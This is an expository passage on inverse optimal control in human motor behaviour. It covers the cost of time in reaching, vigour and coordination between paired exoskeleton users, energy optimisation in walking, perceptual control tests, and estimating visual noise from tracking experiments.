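A smoothness cost always falls as a movement slows down, so a person who minimised only that cost would never finish the movement. The minimum-jerk and minimum-variance models avoid this by taking the duration as given, as *The Effects of Reducing Preparation Time* points out, and the bar study did the same. To predict duration, a model must also penalise slowness. According to the *cost of time* hypothesis, the brain penalises delay. Under this hypothesis, which *Vigour of self-paced reaching movement* (2018) applies to differences between people, some people move faster than others because they value time differently.

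The experimenter can work this price out from the durations that people choose. Let E(A, T) be the least effort needed to cover a distance A in time T, and let G(T) be the cost of taking that time. Slowing down a little saves effort and adds delay, and at the best duration the two effects balance:

G′(T) = −∂E/∂T

We calculate the right-hand side by evaluating the effort model at the duration the person chose for that distance. This gives the slope of G at that duration. Longer reaches take longer, so repeating the calculation for several distances gives the slope at several durations, and integrating the resulting curve gives G.

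Verdel, Berret and Burdet (2026), in *How individual vigor shapes human–human physical interaction*, did this for 20 people who made wrist movements of 18 to 90 degrees at their own pace while wearing a robotic exoskeleton. The average duration in seconds was very close to

T = 0.314A + 0.298

with A in radians, or about 0.40 seconds for the shortest movement and 0.79 for the longest.

The inferred cost of time depends heavily on the effort model. If effort is squared acceleration, the least effort is 12A²/T³ and the cost of time is 36A²/T⁴. With the durations above, this cost rises by nearly 60% from the shortest movement to the longest. If effort is squared jerk, the least effort is 720A²/T⁵ and the cost of time is 3600A²/T⁶, which falls by 60% over the same range. The same durations can therefore make people look either more impatient or less impatient as a movement goes on.

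Verdel and colleagues used an effort cost that combined the squared rate of change of torque with the squared distance to the target, added up over the movement. They set the two weights by trial and error. The distance term already penalises slowness, since a slow hand spends longer away from the target, so their choice of weights partly determined how much of the movement's speed they attributed to the cost of time.

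Changing the conditions tests the model better. Verdel and colleagues had the exoskeleton resist movement in proportion to its speed, at two levels, and people slowed down more under the stronger resistance. Using the costs inferred from unloaded movements, the model could predict the average person's movement durations at both levels. People who moved faster than others in one condition also tended to do so in the other conditions. Verdel and colleagues gave each person a *vigour* score, which is above 1 for someone faster than average, and differences between people accounted for 81% of its variance across the three conditions. This is good evidence that people have a stable tendency to move fast or slowly, but it does not show that the tendency reflects a cost of time.

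It might, for instance, reflect a belief about the body. *Kinematic signatures in reaching movements during spaceflight* (2026), which argues that people underestimate their body mass in microgravity, uses a formula in which a reach of distance d and duration T is worth

(α − amT − bmdⁱ/T²)/(1 + γT)

Here α is the reward for arriving, m is mass, γ sets how quickly value falls with delay, and a, b and i are constants of the effort cost. Both effort terms are proportional to mass, so halving the believed mass has the same effect on the planned duration as doubling the reward. With the study's parameter values and a 12 cm reach, a person who believes the moving mass is 1 kg should plan to take 0.30 seconds, and one who believes it is 2 kg should plan to take 0.39 seconds.

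The cost of time may not be necessary. *Stochastic optimal feedforward-feedback control determines timing and variability of arm movements* (2021) reproduces the timing of simple self-paced pointing from noise and the mechanics of the arm, without such a cost. It leaves open whether the same model could explain why some people are consistently faster than others, or why people speed up for a reward, two facts that the cost of time explains most naturally.

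### Two people, one movement

Verdel and colleagues mainly wanted to find out what happens when people with different vigour move together. They split the 20 participants into ten pairs and connected each pair's exoskeletons with a virtual elastic band, at two levels of stiffness. Only one participant realised that there was a human at the other end.

If each partner had kept to their own timing, the band would have pulled hard on both, and harder in pairs whose vigour differed more. The measured forces were much smaller and did not depend on this difference. Without a load, the pairs moved faster than either partner had moved alone. For the longest movement, slow partners took about 30% less time than they had alone, and fast partners about 20% less. With a load, the pairs moved at roughly the fast partner's solo pace. Yet in five of the six conditions, the slow partner's vigour predicted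 which pairs were faster than others, while the fast partner's vigour did so in only one.

Verdel and colleagues explained this with a single cost for the whole pair, made up of the fast partner's own costs of effort and time plus a penalty on changes in the band's force. The model represents the slow partner as a spread of possible durations, because nobody can know exactly when a partner will finish. The penalty from this uncertainty accumulates for as long as the movement lasts. Finishing early limits that penalty, so the model can make a pair faster than both of its members.

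The model predicted the average duration in 30 combinations of distance, stiffness and load, with a median error of 29 milliseconds for the soft band and 51 for the stiff one. These errors are small, but a much simpler rule, that the pair moves as the fast partner would alone, had median errors of 35 and 38 milliseconds. However, the simple rule cannot produce pairs that move faster than either partner would alone, or explain why the slow partner's vigour matters. In the fuller model, Verdel and colleagues kept the weight on the band's force constant, but they helped the fit by assuming more uncertainty about the slow partner for longer movements and heavier loads, with values from 0.15 to 0.4 seconds. They also modelled only the average pair, so they have not yet used the costs to predict how any particular two people will move together.

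After the pairs separated, the slow partners kept moving faster alone for another block of 100 movements. If vigour reflects a cost of time, practice with a partner changed that cost, or taught the slow partners a faster movement that they kept using.

### Weights that change during a movement

The analyses so far have kept each person's weights fixed throughout each reach. Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) let the weights vary during the movement in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They reused the bar data from 15 of the participants, with seven candidate costs, and divided each movement into short windows with separate weights. Their algorithm looks for weights that make the human movement more probable than a set of alternatives. It then computes the best movement under those weights, adds it to the alternatives and repeats. This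 requires far fewer solutions of the control problem than two-level optimisation.

Mehrdad and colleagues fitted a single schedule of weights to movements from every person and posture, so they did not test whether it would predict a new person or starting position. They report that the schedule cut the error in the joint angles by 27% compared with fixed weights, but their results for the individual postures average 12.5 degrees, against 15.7 with fixed weights, a cut of about a fifth. Most of the gain came from two of the five postures. In one, the error fell from 16.2 to 7.8 degrees, while in three others it fell by about two degrees or less.

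The new weights also imply a different objective. Joint acceleration dominates, with a high weight at the start and end of the reach and a lower one in the middle, where torque change also contributes. Energy contributes little. Mehrdad and colleagues argue that the earlier fits were too poor to support any conclusion about energy, because many mixtures fit equally badly. That is a fair criticism, but their own model has the opposite weakness of being too flexible. For a movement recorded at 50 points in time, it fits seven weights in each of 25 windows, or 175 numbers, while the bar study fitted seven.

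A simple example shows how many movements this freedom can fit. Suppose one joint moves between two fixed angles, starting and ending at rest, and minimises the integral of w(t)a(t)², where a is acceleration and w is a weight that may change over time. A movement is optimal if w(t)a(t) follows a straight line in time. For any movement that speeds up once and then slows down once, we can draw a falling line that crosses zero when the acceleration does, and divide it by the acceleration to get w(t). This weight is never negative, so every such movement minimises weighted squared acceleration for some choice of w(t).

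For a minimum-jerk movement, this schedule is proportional to 1/(s(1 − s)), where s is the fraction of time elapsed. It is high at both ends and lowest in the middle, and a tenth of the way through it is 2.8 times its midpoint value. Mehrdad and colleagues found the same general shape, which they interpret as a strategy of starting gently and then stabilising the hand at the target. However, a person who minimised jerk with a fixed weight would also produce it, because the acceleration of a smooth reach begins and ends at zero. The match is only suggestive, since their arm has two joints and their cost has more terms, but a schedule of weights can easily be just another description of the movement.

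The same doubt applies when researchers add a term to capture a known feature of movement. People take less time to speed up than to slow down (in the bar study, speeding up took 42% of the movement), whereas the minimum-jerk curve is symmetrical. Assila, Braithwaite and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting the kinematic theory of rapid human movement*, combined kinetic energy, jerk and movement time into a cost meant to favour asymmetry. In the version for their arm model, they multiplied the energy and jerk terms by the square of the time since the start, which penalises late movement more heavily. The predicted speeds matched 29 fast arm extensions by one person as closely as a lognormal curve did. In the theory behind that curve, nothing is optimised, and the asymmetry arises from delays that build up along the chain from brain to muscle. The fit therefore doesn't justify the extra terms,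 but correctly predicting how the asymmetry changes when, say, the arm carries a weight would.

### Estimating a cost while the person moves

A robot that helps someone move can use an inferred cost without settling whether the brain computes it. Hafs, Farr and colleagues (2026), in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, built a wrist exoskeleton that estimates its user's cost during the movement. The user tracks a moving target while the exoskeleton carries a 1 kg load, and the assumed cost is

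θ₁ × (position error)² + θ₂ × (velocity error)² + (user's torque)²

The robot has its own cost function, which also includes the user's effort. The controller treats the robot and the user as players in a game and computes a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only its own. The estimation again uses two nested loops. The inner loop solves the game for trial values of θ₁ and θ₂, and the outer loop adjusts those values until the predicted torque resembles the user's torque over the last quarter of a second. Because the robot updates its command every 10 milliseconds, the outer loop tries at most six sets of values and returns the best one.

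In a first test, ten people alternated between tracking actively and relaxing for a minute. The weight on position error, θ₁, rose to a plateau within about 15 seconds of active tracking and dropped quickly when they relaxed. In a second experiment with 20 other people, differences between people accounted for about 74% of the variance in the plateaus. The assistance reduced both their effort and their tracking errors. The estimates were good enough to be useful, although the predicted torque was typically off by about 0.3 newton metres, mostly because it was too low.

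Hafs and colleagues then varied how much the robot was set to reduce its user's effort. As assistance rose, θ₁ fell. The game already accounts for the robot's help, so a user with a fixed cost function who played as the model assumes would push less hard when the robot did more, but the estimated θ₁ would stay the same. Either people cared less about accuracy when they had more help, or they did not respond to the robot as the model assumes, and the model's error showed up as a change in θ₁.

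Hafs and colleagues suggest that the estimated costs could serve as a biomarker for tailoring physical training and rehabilitation. This use requires a level of assistance that is the same at every measurement and not too high. People ranked in roughly the same order on θ₁ at the three lower settings, but their ranking at full assistance was unrelated to the others.

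## Walking with altered energy costs: testing an objective by intervention

People who walk on a treadmill at a fixed speed can take many short steps or fewer long ones. Their energy use, which researchers measure from the gases they breathe, is lowest at an intermediate step rate, and people naturally walk very close to that rate. Researchers using an inverse method would conclude that people minimise energy. But evolution could have shaped the legs and reflexes so that the comfortable step rate also uses the least energy, or people could have found that rate in childhood and kept it as a habit. In both cases, the nervous system might not take energy into account now. More recordings of ordinary walking could not distinguish these explanations, because they all predict the same step rate. In *Humans Can Continuously Optimize Energetic Cost during Walking*, Selinger, O'Connor and colleagues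 (2015) therefore changed which step rate used the least energy.

### Moving the cheapest step rate

Nine people walked at 1.25 metres per second while wearing motorised exoskeletons that resisted knee movement. On one day the resistance increased with step rate, so a slower rate required the least energy. On another day it decreased with step rate, so a faster rate required the least energy.

A 2019 follow-up by Selinger, Wong and colleagues, *How humans initiate energy optimization and converge on their optimal gaits*, gives a rough formula for the energy curve. Let A be the percentage difference from a person's usual step rate, and let ordinary walking at that rate cost 1. Without resistance, the cost is 1 + A²/1000. Resistance that increases with step rate adds

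1/4 + A/60

Walking at the usual rate then uses 25% more energy than before, and the rate that uses the least energy is 8.3% lower than usual. Switching to that rate saves about 6%.

Objectives that give the same best rate in ordinary walking can give different ones after this change. Suppose a walker minimises energy plus a penalty of wA²/1000 for departing from the usual rate. The best A is zero for any w without the exoskeleton, and −8.3/(1 + w) with it. A walker wearing it who cares only about energy (w = 0) should therefore lower the rate by 8.3%, one who gives habit equal weight (w = 1) by 4.2%, and one with a very large w hardly at all.

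On average, people did not change their step rate during the first 12 minutes with the resistance on. Selinger and colleagues then had them spend 15 minutes trying out faster and slower stepping, partly to the beat of a metronome. When people could choose freely again, they moved towards the new optimum, settling 5.7% below their original rate when fast stepping was penalised and 6.9% above it when slow stepping was. They used 8.1% and 4.0% less energy, respectively, than they would have at their original rate under the same resistance.

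People also seemed to remember the new optimum. After the metronome had held them 10% away from their original rate, they returned to the new optimum within seconds. Known sensors of energy use, such as those that monitor blood gases, are probably too slow to guide this return, so Selinger and colleagues concluded that people had learned to predict which rate used less energy. When the resistance was turned off, people kept to the new rate for minutes, although it now used more energy than their original one.

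These results rule out a step rate permanently fixed by evolution or childhood habit. They also rule out simple avoidance of resistance at the knee, because people released from a rate with little resistance moved to one with more. They are weaker evidence that energy is the whole objective. On the rough curve above, a person who lowers their step rate by 5.7% uses only 0.6% more energy than the minimum, and a w of about 0.5 would produce that choice. The experiment measured energy at the final rate and at 5% on either side, which is too coarse to detect such a small difference.

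### Who adapts, and after what experience

The follow-up tested 36 new people with the resistance that penalised fast stepping. Six adapted without guidance, lowering their step rate by 8.0% on average with a time constant of about 66 seconds, while the other 30 stayed at their usual rate. Before the resistance came on, the six had varied more from step to step (a standard deviation in step rate of 1.5%, against 1.1% for the others), so they may have sampled more of the new energy curve by accident.

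How those 30 people walked next depended on the rates they had just tried. Those who had first followed the metronome at a fast, high-energy rate went straight back to their usual rate when it stopped. Those who had first followed it at 15% below their usual rate gradually increased their rate over tens of seconds and settled 6.6% below usual, close to the optimum, although the metronome had not been set to that rate. Another group followed the metronome through the whole range but returned to their usual rate just before choosing, and they did not adapt at first. The groups held at a fast or slow rate had only four or five people each. But by the end of the session, people converged on the new optimum from both directions, so they were not just staying near the last rate they had tried.

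To explain this, Selinger and colleagues built a learning model that stores a predicted cost for each step rate and chooses the rate with the lowest. After each step, it moves the prediction for that rate halfway towards the cost of that step. This model always adapts without help, like the six. To reproduce the other 30, they added a rule: until the walker encounters a gait with a lower cost than the current one, any change in cost shifts all the predictions equally. A walker who believes that the exoskeleton has raised the cost of every step rate equally has no reason to change. Behaviour that looks indifferent to a cost may therefore come from a mistaken belief, as with the driver who has not noticed the crosswind.

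Other experiments have found weaker adaptation or none. Wong, Selinger and Donelan (2019), in *Is natural variability in gait sufficient to initiate spontaneous energy optimization*, sent ten people outdoors in the exoskeletons, over slopes and around bends. Their gait varied 3.7 times as much as on a treadmill, and they often happened to use the gait that required the least energy. Adopting it would have cut their energy use by 8%, but after 20 minutes and two kilometres they showed no consistent change towards it.

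In *Increasing the gradient of energetic cost does not initiate adaptation*, Simha, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested whether people would adapt their step rate if energy cost changed more steeply with it. A cable pulled 11 treadmill walkers backwards at the waist, with a force that depended on their step rate. In the steepest condition, people's natural variation between steps changed their energy cost by about 10%. On average, people did not adapt in any condition. The savings may have been too small or too hard to notice. Simha and colleagues doubt that they were too small, because people in an earlier study adapted after a metronome had guided them to a saving of only 3.5%. In the intermediate condition, a metronome then held people at a step rate that used less energy for five minutes. Afterwards they settled 1.4 standard deviations below their original rate, measured against each person's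 natural variation between steps, while the rate that used the least energy was 6.1 standard deviations below. About half of this shift had been present before the metronome started.

Taken at face value, that result gives a w of about 3.3 by the earlier calculation, so these walkers would appear to care more about habit than about energy. Lack of time probably doesn't fully explain this, because the slow part of the adaptation had an average time constant of 190 seconds and would have been about four-fifths complete after five minutes, although this varied enormously between people. Simha and colleagues suggest that the objective may combine energy with stability and accuracy, or that the nervous system relies on an imperfect signal of energy use. The exoskeleton and the cable give quite different estimates of the same trade-off, which makes it hard to treat w as a fixed property of a person.

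People adapt their step width as well as their step rate. Abram, Selinger and Donelan (2019) found that people moved towards the new energetic minimum once they had enough experience of the altered energy costs.

### Habitual muscles and good-enough control

The wrist experiments of de Rugy and colleagues, in which people kept activating a disconnected muscle, used the same logic but seemed to support the opposite conclusion. In a second experiment, the computer made the output of one muscle erratic, so people missed when they relied on it. After 768 trials they still used it as much as before.

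One objection is that people could feel the true force at their wrist, which conflicted with what they saw on the screen. De Rugy and colleagues therefore weakened a real muscle by stretching it while electrical stimulation made it contract. A model that minimised squared muscle activity predicted that people would activate the weakened muscle 17% more. They activated it 80% more, close to what they would have done by scaling up their old pattern.

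Another possibility is that the nervous system cannot produce the better patterns. The experimenters tested this by having the computer translate people's muscle activity as if their forearm were rotated to a different position. People already use suitable patterns when their forearm is actually rotated that way, but in the test they mostly kept to the patterns for their arm's real position.

In *Learning to Use Muscles*, Loeb (2021) uses these findings to argue more generally for "good-enough" control. He proposes that people acquire a repertoire of movements by trial and error, starting with millions of attempts in infancy, and then recall these movements or interpolate between them rather than computing an optimum for each task. Loeb accepts that the brain may use explicit models to control the eye, which has six muscles and almost no inertia, but argues that limbs are far too complicated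 for this. He also objects to the claim that people behave "as if" they were optimising, because if it is only a metaphor, it means little more than that people improve with practice.

The disagreement with the walking experiments is smaller than it looks. Most walkers also kept their old habits until experimenters made them experience a gait that used less energy, and the wrist subjects got no equivalent practice at leaving the useless muscle relaxed. The wrist subjects also had five muscles to adjust, whereas walkers had one quantity. The learning model for walking stores the results of past steps and recalls the best one, which is close to Loeb's proposed mechanism. Researchers still dispute whether energy guides this learning and how near to the optimum it ends.

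Muscle habits can also change. *A modular architecture for trial-by-trial learning of redundant muscle activity patterns* (Dal'Bello, Berger and colleagues, 2026) reviews "virtual surgery" experiments, in which a computer changes the direction that each muscle pushes a cursor. People adapt faster when they can recombine their existing *synergies*, groups of muscles that they activate together in fixed proportions, than when the task requires new patterns.

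In the model that Dal'Bello and colleagues propose, learning mainly reduces errors in force, while a weak penalty on effort gradually shrinks all muscle activity. This suggests another explanation for the result with the disconnected wrist muscle. Once the learner has discovered that the muscle does nothing, only the effort penalty continues to change the muscle's activity. If the penalty reduced the muscle's share in each synergy by 0.01% per trial, that share would fall by only about 7% in 768 trials. The learner would be minimising effort, but would appear to be acting from habit throughout the experiment. The erratic muscle is harder to explain this way, because it did cause errors.

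Synergies offer a compromise between habit and optimality. *Effort minimization and synergistic muscle recruitment for three-dimensional force generation* found that minimising effort over synergies gave smaller prediction errors for the elbow and shoulder muscles than minimising it over individual muscles. The review *Neuromuscular control* notes that muscle activity and energy use both fall as people learn new tasks, which supports some role for effort. But models based on effort regularly underestimate how much people tense opposing muscles together. Loeb's explanation is that tensing them stiffens the joint and resists unexpected pushes before any reflex could respond.

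*Optimization and variability can coexist* (Holmes, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2025) shows that variability is compatible with near-optimal performance, which weakens another argument for good-enough control, based on how much people differ. Near an optimum, some combinations of parameters can change a great deal with little loss of performance. On the walking curve, for example, any step rate within about 3% of the usual one uses less than 1% more energy. This defends optimality as a principle, but it also makes an objective harder to infer, as in the bar-reaching task.

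### Testing for a controlled variable

William Powers, the founder of perceptual control theory, proposed a more general way to test what someone is controlling. In his theory, people act to keep certain perceptions close to reference values. In his *test for the controlled variable*, an experimenter picks a candidate variable, works out how far a disturbance would move it if the person did nothing, and then applies the disturbance. If the variable moves much less than predicted, the person may be controlling it. The experimenter then looks for the action that cancels the disturbance, and checks that the person stops cancelling it when they can no longer perceive the variable.

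Suppose a person uses one hand to hold a cursor on a target. While nothing disturbs the cursor, the hand, the cursor and the gap between cursor and target all stay constant, so the person could be controlling any of the three. The experimenter's software then shifts the cursor 10 cm to the right. If the person responds to each centimetre of error with nine centimetres of hand movement, the hand moves 9 cm to the left and the cursor ends up only 1 cm from where it started. This rules out the hand's position as the controlled variable, since the person let it change by 9 cm. To tell whether the person is controlling the cursor's position or the gap between cursor and target, the experimenter has to move the target.

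| What the person controls | Hand movement when the cursor shifts 10 cm right | Hand movement when the target moves 10 cm right |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the hand | None | None |
| Position of the cursor on the screen | 9 cm left | None |
| Gap between cursor and target | 9 cm left | 9 cm right |

Energy use in walking needs a slightly different test, because people are not trying to hold it at a fixed value. The exoskeleton raised energy use at every step rate near the usual one, so no nearby rate would have brought it back to normal. The evidence is that people moved to the rate at which they used the least energy. Step rate itself behaves more like one of Powers's variables, because people return to their preferred rate within seconds of a disturbance. Experience of new energy demands changes the preferred rate over a longer period.

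### Correlations inside a closed loop

It may seem that an observer could measure the person's response without disturbing anything, by recording the natural wobble of the hand and cursor. This can give badly wrong answers. Let c be the cursor's distance to the right of a fixed target, h the hand's position, d the shift that the software adds and n the hand's own random movement. Then

c = h + d and h = −9c + n

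The cursor's position affects the hand, and the hand affects the cursor. If d is zero, c and h are always equal, so the recording shows the cursor moving right whenever the hand does. This reflects how the hand moves the cursor and doesn't show how the person responds to it. If d and n vary independently by the same amount, a regression of h on c gives a slope of −4 instead of −9. If n has three times the standard deviation of d, the slope is zero, and a person who corrects 90% of every disturbance seems not to respond to the cursor.

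The experimenter can remove the bias by generating and recording a disturbance, d. Because d is unrelated to the hand's own wobble, the wobble averages out. For each centimetre of d, the hand moves −0.9 cm on average and the cursor moves 0.1 cm, and the ratio is −9, the true response. A delay between seeing and acting can also remove the bias, but only if the hand's random movements at one moment are unrelated to those at the next, which is not true of tremor or slow drift.

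Errors of this kind also make the inferred cost wrong. In the lane example, where λ = 1/k², an observer who measured a gain of 4 when the true gain was 9 would overestimate the steering cost λ about fivefold. Even a correctly measured gain does not always identify the cost, as the cursor example with two state variables showed. In such cases, the experimenter has to change the plant or the costs themselves, as in the exoskeleton experiment.

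Walkers may face the same problem as the observer. Outdoors, their energy use changes with slope and speed as well as step rate, and Simha and colleagues suspect that the nervous system could not tell which changes its own choices had caused. On this view, the metronome helped people on the treadmill because it varied their step rate while everything else stayed the same.

A disturbance can distinguish two possible objectives only if they predict different behaviour under it. *Human-in-the-loop optimization of wearable device parameters using an EMG-based objective function* reports that a measure based on the electrical activity of muscles correlates highly with energy use during walking, and that searching for the step rate that minimised this measure also reduced people's energy use. Walkers who were minimising muscle activity could therefore have behaved much like the people in the exoskeletons.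 To tell the two objectives apart, an experimenter would need a device that makes the step rate with the least muscle activity differ from the one with the least energy use. This should be possible in principle, because a muscle producing the same force uses different amounts of energy when shortening and lengthening.

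## Following a moving target: separating perception from cost

In a tracking experiment, a person uses a mouse to keep a cursor on a target that drifts unpredictably across a screen. The computer generates and records the drift, so researchers can use it as a known disturbance to work out how the person responds inside the closed loop. Vision researchers use such tasks to measure how well people see. In a conventional experiment, people judge hundreds of brief displays one at a time, which is tedious, especially for untrained volunteers. *Continuous psychophysics* replaces these judgements with a few minutes of tracking.

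A cursor can lag behind its target for reasons other than poor vision. The person may dislike the effort of moving quickly or misjudge how the target moves, and an unsteady hand adds further errors. Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, developed a method that estimates all of these factors at once.

### Blurred vision or reluctance to move

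Suppose that the target takes a random step in every video frame, with a standard deviation of one pixel. Ana sees its position with a random error of 6 pixels in each frame, but movement costs her nothing and her hand is perfectly steady. She runs a Kalman filter and always puts the cursor at her best estimate of the target's position. Because each glimpse is unreliable, she moves her estimate only a fraction K of the way towards it, where

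K = 2/(1 + √(1 + 4σ²/q²))

Here σ is her visual error and q is the size of the target's steps, which gives K = 0.15.

Ben sees the target perfectly but dislikes effort. He minimises the squared gap between cursor and target plus λ times his squared movement, added up over all frames. The linear-quadratic regulator closes a fraction L of the gap in each frame, where

L = 2/(1 + √(1 + 4λ))

If λ is 36, L is also 0.15. Ana's visual errors make her cursor jitter by Kσ, or 0.92 pixels per frame. If Ben's hand has a random error of the same size, the two cursors have identical statistics apart from a one-frame delay. An observer who fits a Kalman filter to Ben's tracking will conclude that he sees the target with an error of 6 pixels.

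Changing the target's motion separates them. If the target's steps double in size, Ana should rely more on what she has just seen, so K rises to 0.28 and her jitter rises to 1.7 pixels. Ben's gain and jitter stay the same because L does not depend on the size of the target's steps.

Most people have some of Ana's problem and some of Ben's. Their estimate follows the target at a rate set by K, and their cursor follows the estimate at a rate set by L. Swapping the two values leaves the average response to the target unchanged, so we can't tell from the average whether a person is slow to see or slow to move. But the hand also makes random errors, and if people can see their own cursor clearly, they correct these errors at a rate that depends only on L. An analysis of every frame can therefore extract more information than an analysis of the average response alone.

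### The likelihood of a recording

Let x hold the true positions of the target and cursor, and let x̂ hold the person's estimates of them. As with the driver, the experimenter knows x but not x̂. The person senses Cx plus noise, corrects the estimate with a Kalman gain K, and acts according to u = −Lx̂. (With several state variables, K and L are matrices.) Substituting these rules into the plant and filter equations gives

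x(t+1) = Ax(t) − BLx̂(t) + noise

x̂(t+1) = KCAx(t) + (A − BL − KCA)x̂(t) + noise

Both lines use only values from the previous frame, so the true state and the estimate together form one larger linear system with Gaussian noise. The experimenter can run a second Kalman filter on this system to track what the person believes.

Suppose L is 0.15 and the hand adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 pixels. From the recording so far, the experimenter infers that the person believes the target is 4 pixels to the right of the cursor, give or take 2. The prediction for the cursor's movement in the next frame is then a bell curve centred on 0.6 pixels to the right, with a standard deviation of 0.58. If the cursor moves 1.2 pixels, the height of the curve at 1.2 is this frame's contribution to the likelihood. The large movement also suggests that the person believes the target is further away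 than the experimenter thought, so the estimate rises to 5.1 pixels, give or take 1.7. Before the next frame, the experimenter adjusts this estimate to allow for what the person will have seen in the meantime.

Straub and Rothkopf combine the likelihood of the whole recording with broad prior distributions over the parameters, then use a sampling algorithm that draws parameter combinations in proportion to their posterior probability. The samples give a range of plausible values for each parameter and show which parameters trade off against each other.

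The model needs only a small change to allow for false beliefs. The true matrices still determine how the target and cursor move, but the matrices that the person believes in determine their predictions and the gains K and L. In Straub and Rothkopf's model, the person can believe that the target's random steps are larger or smaller than they are, and that the target also has a velocity that drifts over time.

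Straub and Rothkopf compared four models, each of which contains the previous one as a special case.

| Model | What the person does | Parameters to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | Puts the cursor at the best estimate of the target's position | Visual noise |
| Optimal actor | Also has an imprecise hand and an uncertain view of the cursor | Adds action noise and uncertainty about the cursor |
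| Bounded actor | Also dislikes effort | Adds the effort cost λ |
| Subjective actor | Also may be wrong about how the target moves | Adds the believed randomness of the target's position and velocity |

In simulations, the two models without an effort cost overestimated visual noise when the simulated person disliked effort, and the ideal observer overestimated it more. With the full model, two minutes of simulated tracking gave a 95% interval for visual noise that ran on average from 0.8 to 1.3 times the true value. Straub and Rothkopf cite simulations in which 800 conventional judgements, which take about 20 minutes, gave an interval from 0.6 to 1.6 times the true value. Tracking therefore seems at least ten times as efficient, provided that people track as the model assumes.

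### Tracking against conventional thresholds

The main test used data that Kathryn Bonnen and colleagues had collected from three people. The target was a blurred blob on a background of flickering noise, and the experimenters varied its visibility by using six blob widths. Each person tracked the blob for 20 trials of 20 seconds at each width. The same people had also done a conventional task in which they compared the blob's position in two brief displays, which gave a separate measure of how well each of them saw it.

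Straub and Rothkopf estimated visual noise separately for each blob width but assumed that effort cost, action noise and uncertainty about the cursor stayed the same. This assumption helps separate Ana's problem from Ben's, since only visual noise may change with visibility. For the five more visible blobs, the ideal observer model's estimates of visual noise were on average 1.73 times as large as those from the conventional task. The subjective actor model reduced this ratio to 1.20. Both models' estimates correlated highly with the conventional ones (above 0.88 for every person), so the ideal observer model already ranked the blobs well by visibility, and the subjective actor model mainly corrected the scale.

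The ratio of 1.20 depends on how Straub and Rothkopf converted between the tasks. The tracking model describes the noise in a single frame, but each display in the conventional task lasted 15 frames, and they assumed that people combined all 15 perfectly. If people used only as much information as ten frames contain, the ratio would be 1.47. The ideal observer's ratio would rise by the same proportion, so the subjective actor's would still be closer to full agreement.

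For the least visible blob, the ratios were 2.20 and 2.93, a bias that had not appeared in the simulations. Straub and Rothkopf suggest that people may have given up tracking a blob they could still partly see, which would violate the assumption of a constant effort cost. Alternatively, the visual system may pool information over longer periods when contrast is low.

The subjective actor also reproduced the timing of people's responses better than the ideal observer did. Straub and Rothkopf correlated the target's velocity with the cursor's velocity at a range of delays. The resulting curve shows how quickly and for how long the hand responds. The subjective actor's curves had a correlation of 0.86 with people's curves, compared with 0.61 for the ideal observer's.

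Straub and Rothkopf compared the models using an information criterion that estimates how well each would predict new data, which guards against rewarding extra parameters. The subjective actor model received more than 98% of the weight for each of the three people. This overstates the evidence, because the models assume that noise is independent between frames, which are only a sixtieth of a second apart. A hand can't change its errors that fast, so neighbouring frames partly repeat the same information. Straub and Rothkopf acknowledge the problem but see no reason why it should favour one model over another.

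A second dataset provides a stronger test. Three people tracked a target with a finger while the size of its random steps varied across five conditions. Varying the step size is the change that would distinguish Ana from Ben. The subjective actor predicted best for two people and the bounded actor for the third. Straub and Rothkopf then fitted each model to four conditions and predicted the one they had left out. The subjective actor did best in every case except one condition for one person. Its estimates of visual noise also changed least with the choice of conditions, with a standard deviation of 0.25 arcminutes, compared with 0.52 for the ideal observer. The subjective actor also did best on eye-movement data from one person, two macaques and a marmoset who followed a moving pattern with their gaze.

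These results are good evidence that tracking reflects more than vision, but the inferred beliefs are less certain. Two of the three people in the blob experiment were inferred to believe that the target had a velocity of its own, although its steps were independent. Such a belief makes a person overshoot when the target turns back. But a real arm may also overshoot because it is heavy, whereas the model's cursor has no inertia and moves at whatever speed the person commands. The inferred false belief could therefore reflect the mechanics of the arm. Adding weight to the hand would test this, since it should not change what people believe about the target.

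Effort and motor noise may also matter less in some tasks. *A comparative analysis of perceptual noise in lateral and depth motion*, an eye-tracking study, found that its estimates of uncertainty about speed were not significantly higher than those from earlier judgement tasks. Its targets moved more predictably than a random walk, which may have reduced the role of motor noise. However, it compared its results with those of other studies rather than giving the same people both kinds of task.

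### Noise that grows with the command

The tracking model treats the hand's errors as equally large whether it is moving fast or slowly. Ignoring the way that motor noise grows with the command can distort the inferred cost. Suppose a person has one chance to correct an error e with a movement w, and that the movement misses by a random amount with standard deviation s times w. The expected cost is

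(e − w)² + s²w² + λw²

The best movement is w = e/(1 + λ + s²), so noise affects the average correction exactly as an effort cost would. A person with s = 0.5 who doesn't mind effort (λ = 0) corrects 80% of the error, as does a person with a perfectly steady hand (s = 0) and λ = 0.25. An observer who assumes constant noise will infer λ + s² instead of λ. Only the first person's movements become more scattered as the correction gets larger.

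*Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic Gaussian and Linear-Quadratic Sensorimotor Control Models* (2022) shows that this holds generally. When noise depends on the signal, even the average movement depends on the noise parameters, so an experimenter has to identify those parameters together with the cost.

Schultheis and colleagues extended the joint likelihood to noise whose size depends on the command. They have to compute the filter and the control gains in alternation, and they also have to approximate the distribution of the noise term. The command depends on the person's estimate, which the experimenter is uncertain about, so the noise term is a product of two uncertain quantities and is no longer Gaussian. At each time step, they replace its distribution with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, and the calculation then proceeds as before.

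The method was tested on simulated single-joint reaches with three unknown costs, on final velocity, final acceleration, and the motor command throughout. Its typical error, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.027, compared with 1.766 for a version that left out signal-dependent noise. Knowing how noisy a person is on average is not enough to recover the costs accurately. When the second version was given constant noise of the correct average size, its error was still 0.702, which means its cost estimates were typically wrong by a factor of two or more.

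The method could also recover what the simulated agent believed about its position, velocity and acceleration from noisy recordings of position alone. Schultheis and colleagues then applied it to a monkey's reaches. Movements simulated with the inferred costs looked much like the real ones, but there were no independent measurements of the monkey's costs and beliefs to check the inferences against.

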